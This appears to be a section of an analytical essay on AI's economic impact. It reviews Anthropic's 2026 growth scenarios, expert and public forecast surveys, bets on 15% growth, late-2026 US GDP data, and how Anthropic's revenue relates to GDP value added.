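Anthropic has also published a formal model, produced for its research institute, the Anthropic Institute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic sells AI and benefits when people expect it to be valuable, so the model's assumptions deserve careful checking. The paper lists all of them. Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on an early draft but were not asked to endorse it.

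In the model, AI's effect on output depends mainly on the product of three numbers: the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the productivity gain each time they do. What happens to workers depends on other inputs, such as how much AI use replaces people instead of assisting them and how easily those who lose their jobs can change occupation.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
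|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time at that rate | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |
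| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are changes in the logarithm of output, which are slightly lower than ordinary percentage growth rates. A log change of 15.4% equals ordinary growth of 16.6%, so Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page about the model, gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for growth of 15%, while the usual formula gives 5.0 years.

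All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can affect 14% of tasks, and people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. By the start of 2030, that share of all tasks triples in the modest scenario and rises more than twentyfold in the extreme scenario, where the logarithm of the gain per task also nearly doubles.

In the extreme scenario, rising productivity accounts for 7.3 percentage points of the 15.4% growth. Most of the rest comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. The result therefore depends on how readily businesses can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases the amount of capital by 3%. If it increased the amount by only 1%, GDP would be 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%.

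Also, growth of 15% would probably not last. In the model, AI use follows an S-shaped curve and is limited to cognitive work, which is 62% of all work. By 2030 AI already covers 30% of all work, so its coverage could double only once more. Growth would eventually slow unless the gain per task kept rising or AI spread to physical work. The extreme scenario is therefore closer to a rapid one-off jump than to a new growth mode.

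The model leaves out robots almost entirely, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. It also leaves out most of the ways AI could help build better AI. Research benefits so little in the model that the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% higher in the extreme scenario, a figure they describe as probably a lower bound. Both omissions make the model's growth slower than it might be. The model also omits things that could reduce growth, such as recessions, financial crises, political opposition to data centres, and the possibility that unemployed workers spend less, causing other people to lose their jobs.

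Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Moll and Imas point out that growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario, but this is weak support for their scepticism, since the paper gives no reason to think that scenario is less likely than the others. Anthropic reports that some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

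EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic said American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a singularity, a prospect he called outlandish. The extreme scenario gives $44.4 trillion, so this is probably the same estimate.

Korinek told Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, that he expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading. GDP may be a poor early guide because it hardly differs across the three scenarios before 2028. The share of tasks people do with AI should diverge sooner.

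### What economists and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey on the same question between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger and colleagues report answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average. Few of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted took part, so those who did may be unusual, although weighting the economists by experience and region barely changed their group's results.

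Respondents first forecast average US economic growth for 2025 to 2029. They then repeated the forecast assuming rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Growth, 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Doubling time at that rate |
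|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 16 years |

Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% probability, but their median growth forecast for this decade would rise by only 0.8 percentage points if they were certain of it. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

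This also limits how much recent progress should change the forecasts. The survey closed before OpenAI's AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so the 14% is probably too low now. But the forecasts for rapid progress already assume such abilities, so new mathematical breakthroughs give economists less reason to revise them.

The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth is still hard to reconcile with the growth models. If machines can do most physical and cognitive work as cheaply and reliably as people, the economy is close to Korinek's third age, where investment can buy more workers. A 20-year doubling time then requires two decades of slow adoption, persistent weak links or low investment. Economists were much less sure of this forecast than of their main one, with a median range of 1% to 7%. The AI experts' range was 2.3% to 9.3%,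 and even its upper end was below Davidson's explosive growth.

EconoTimes reports that in a later survey by the institute, roughly four in five people in every group thought little about the world would look different by the end of 2030. That question was about how the world would look, not about GDP, and data centres and software might double output without visibly changing most places.

Anthropic's survey seems to show a more optimistic public. In August 2026, 10,980 American adults answered questions about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Korinek and colleagues fed the answers into their model, and the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. Growth averaged about 3.4% a year over 2024 to 2030, still a percentage point above the public's direct forecast in the earlier survey. Much of the gap probably comes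 from the method, because people who are asked about growth start from the growth they know, whereas Anthropic asked about AI and the growth figure came from a model.

### Betting on 15% growth

Several people have bet their own money on whether AI will bring explosive growth. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which the parties agreed in August, one side wins if American output per head grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, a co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, staked $10,000 on this happening, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll and Andrew Ho bet against it, staking $40,000 and $200,000 respectively.

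The bet depends on the official quarterly figures. Output per head in some quarter must be at least 15% higher than its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. This excludes recoveries from a recession. Only humans count as heads, even if statisticians one day include AI systems in the population.

The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000. If p is the probability that growth reaches 15%, its expected gain is

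240,000 × p − 60,000 × (1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 20%. The bet therefore shows that one side thinks the probability is above 20% and the other below it. It doesn't show by how much. MacAskill's side may need to be more confident than 20%, because money is worth less to people who have become much richer, and a winner can't collect at all if AI causes a catastrophe first. Inflation adjustment doesn't solve either problem. MacAskill would direct any winnings to charity.

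Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, the fast-growth side would win the bet around the start of 2030. Output per head rises about 16% in the final year if population grows at the same 0.33% a year as the model's labour force. Growth in the substantial scenario would fall far short of what the bet requires, as would Moll and Imas's 4% to 5%.

EconoTimes gave different details in November, citing the economist Arnold Kling. In that account, Moll's side stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill, and Robin Hanson is on Moll's side. Neither Patel nor Hanson appears in the August terms, so this may be an additional bet. Hanson's position would be consistent with his theory because, although he expects a new growth mode to be extremely fast, most of his sample dates for its arrival are already past or well after 2033.

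An earlier bet used a higher threshold and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett wins if either gross world product or world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any single year before 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. The energy measure avoids some of Trammell's objections to measuring real output. Ted Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, again at odds that imply a 20% probability. Both stakes are in shares of a stock-market fund bought in 2023, so the prize would probably be worth more if growth exploded.

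### Growth figures in late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose about 1.1% during those three months, which would amount to 4.3% if it continued for a year. The bureau had first estimated the rate at 3.4%.

The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (Hou, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

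| Economy and period | Growth, annual rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2% | 347 years |
| United States, second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| United States, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| United States, 2026 (IMF forecast) | 2.3% | 30 years |
| World, 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| World, 2026 (IMF forecast) | 3.1% | 23 years |
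| World, 2027 (IMF forecast) | 3.4% | 21 years |

The American doubling time fell from 347 years to 16 within three quarters, so a single quarter is very weak evidence of the trend. Even a full year of 4.3% growth would be slower than 1999, when output grew 4.7% during the dot-com boom. World growth is about the same as it has been for decades, and the IMF expects it to be slower this year than last, partly because conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices.

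AI contributed to the strong third-quarter growth. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in software and the AI buildout. But building a data centre raises GDP just as building a hotel does. The spending shows that investors expect AI to be useful, but it isn't evidence that AI has already made workers more productive. The IMF likewise treats AI as currently boosting demand and leaves open whether higher productivity will follow.

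In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on overall productivity growth appear small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think this mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Adoption is rising quickly, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect AI's effects on productivity to become large and persistent. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it misses any change since the summer.

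Labour's share of income is harder to interpret. It should fall if AI replaces human labour as the limiting input, and Brown reports that it reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's model uses a conventional round value of 60%. But the share has been falling since the 1980s, so a new low is only weak evidence that anything has changed.

### Anthropic's revenue and GDP

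Hanson argues that a new growth mode would start as a fast-growing sector too small to show in total growth, and Anthropic is a good candidate to examine. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Revenue therefore grew about twelvefold in a year, doubling about every 3.3 months.

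Growth slowed sharply at the end of that period. Revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter (a doubling time of 2.3 months) and about 47% in the third (5.4 months). One slower quarter doesn't establish a trend, but a new growth mode would require sustained doubling. A company can also grow by taking customers from rivals, so the AI sector as a whole may be growing more slowly.

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of American GDP, which is over $30 trillion. A year earlier, the share was 0.02%. If revenue kept doubling every 5.4 months, it would reach 1% of GDP in about a year and equal GDP in about four years. Either growth will slow well before then, or the economy around Anthropic will have to change a great deal.

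Revenue also overstates how much a company adds to GDP. GDP counts value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms to produce its output. Suppose a law firm sells $500 of advice to households. It pays an AI company $100, the AI company pays a data centre $60, and the data centre pays $10 for electricity.

| Business | Revenue | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
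|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| AI company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Data centre | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| Power station | $10 | – | $10 |
| Total | $670 | $170 | $500 |

Revenues add up to $670, but households bought only $500 of advice. The extra $170 comes from counting the same electricity, computing and AI services more than once. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. Gross output includes this double counting, so the developers' share of value added could be quite different.

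AI revenue can rise without any increase in GDP. If a law firm pays an AI company $100 for research it used to buy from outside researchers for the same amount, and its clients get the same advice at the same price, the AI company's revenue rises by $100 but GDP stays the same. GDP rises once the law firm produces more or better advice, or the researchers find other useful work.

Anthropic's value added is probably well below its revenue, because it buys so much computing power from other companies. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Value added is the sum of wages, depreciation and operating profit, so Anthropic's was less than its wages and depreciation combined, leaving aside any research that statisticians count as investment. The money it spends on computing can still add to GDP as value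 added at the data centres.

Even if all of Anthropic's revenue were value added, its increase over the year would have raised American growth by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the normal variation between quarters. A larger effect would have to come from its customers using AI to produce more with the same workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues looked for this effect, which was still small by the middle of 2026.
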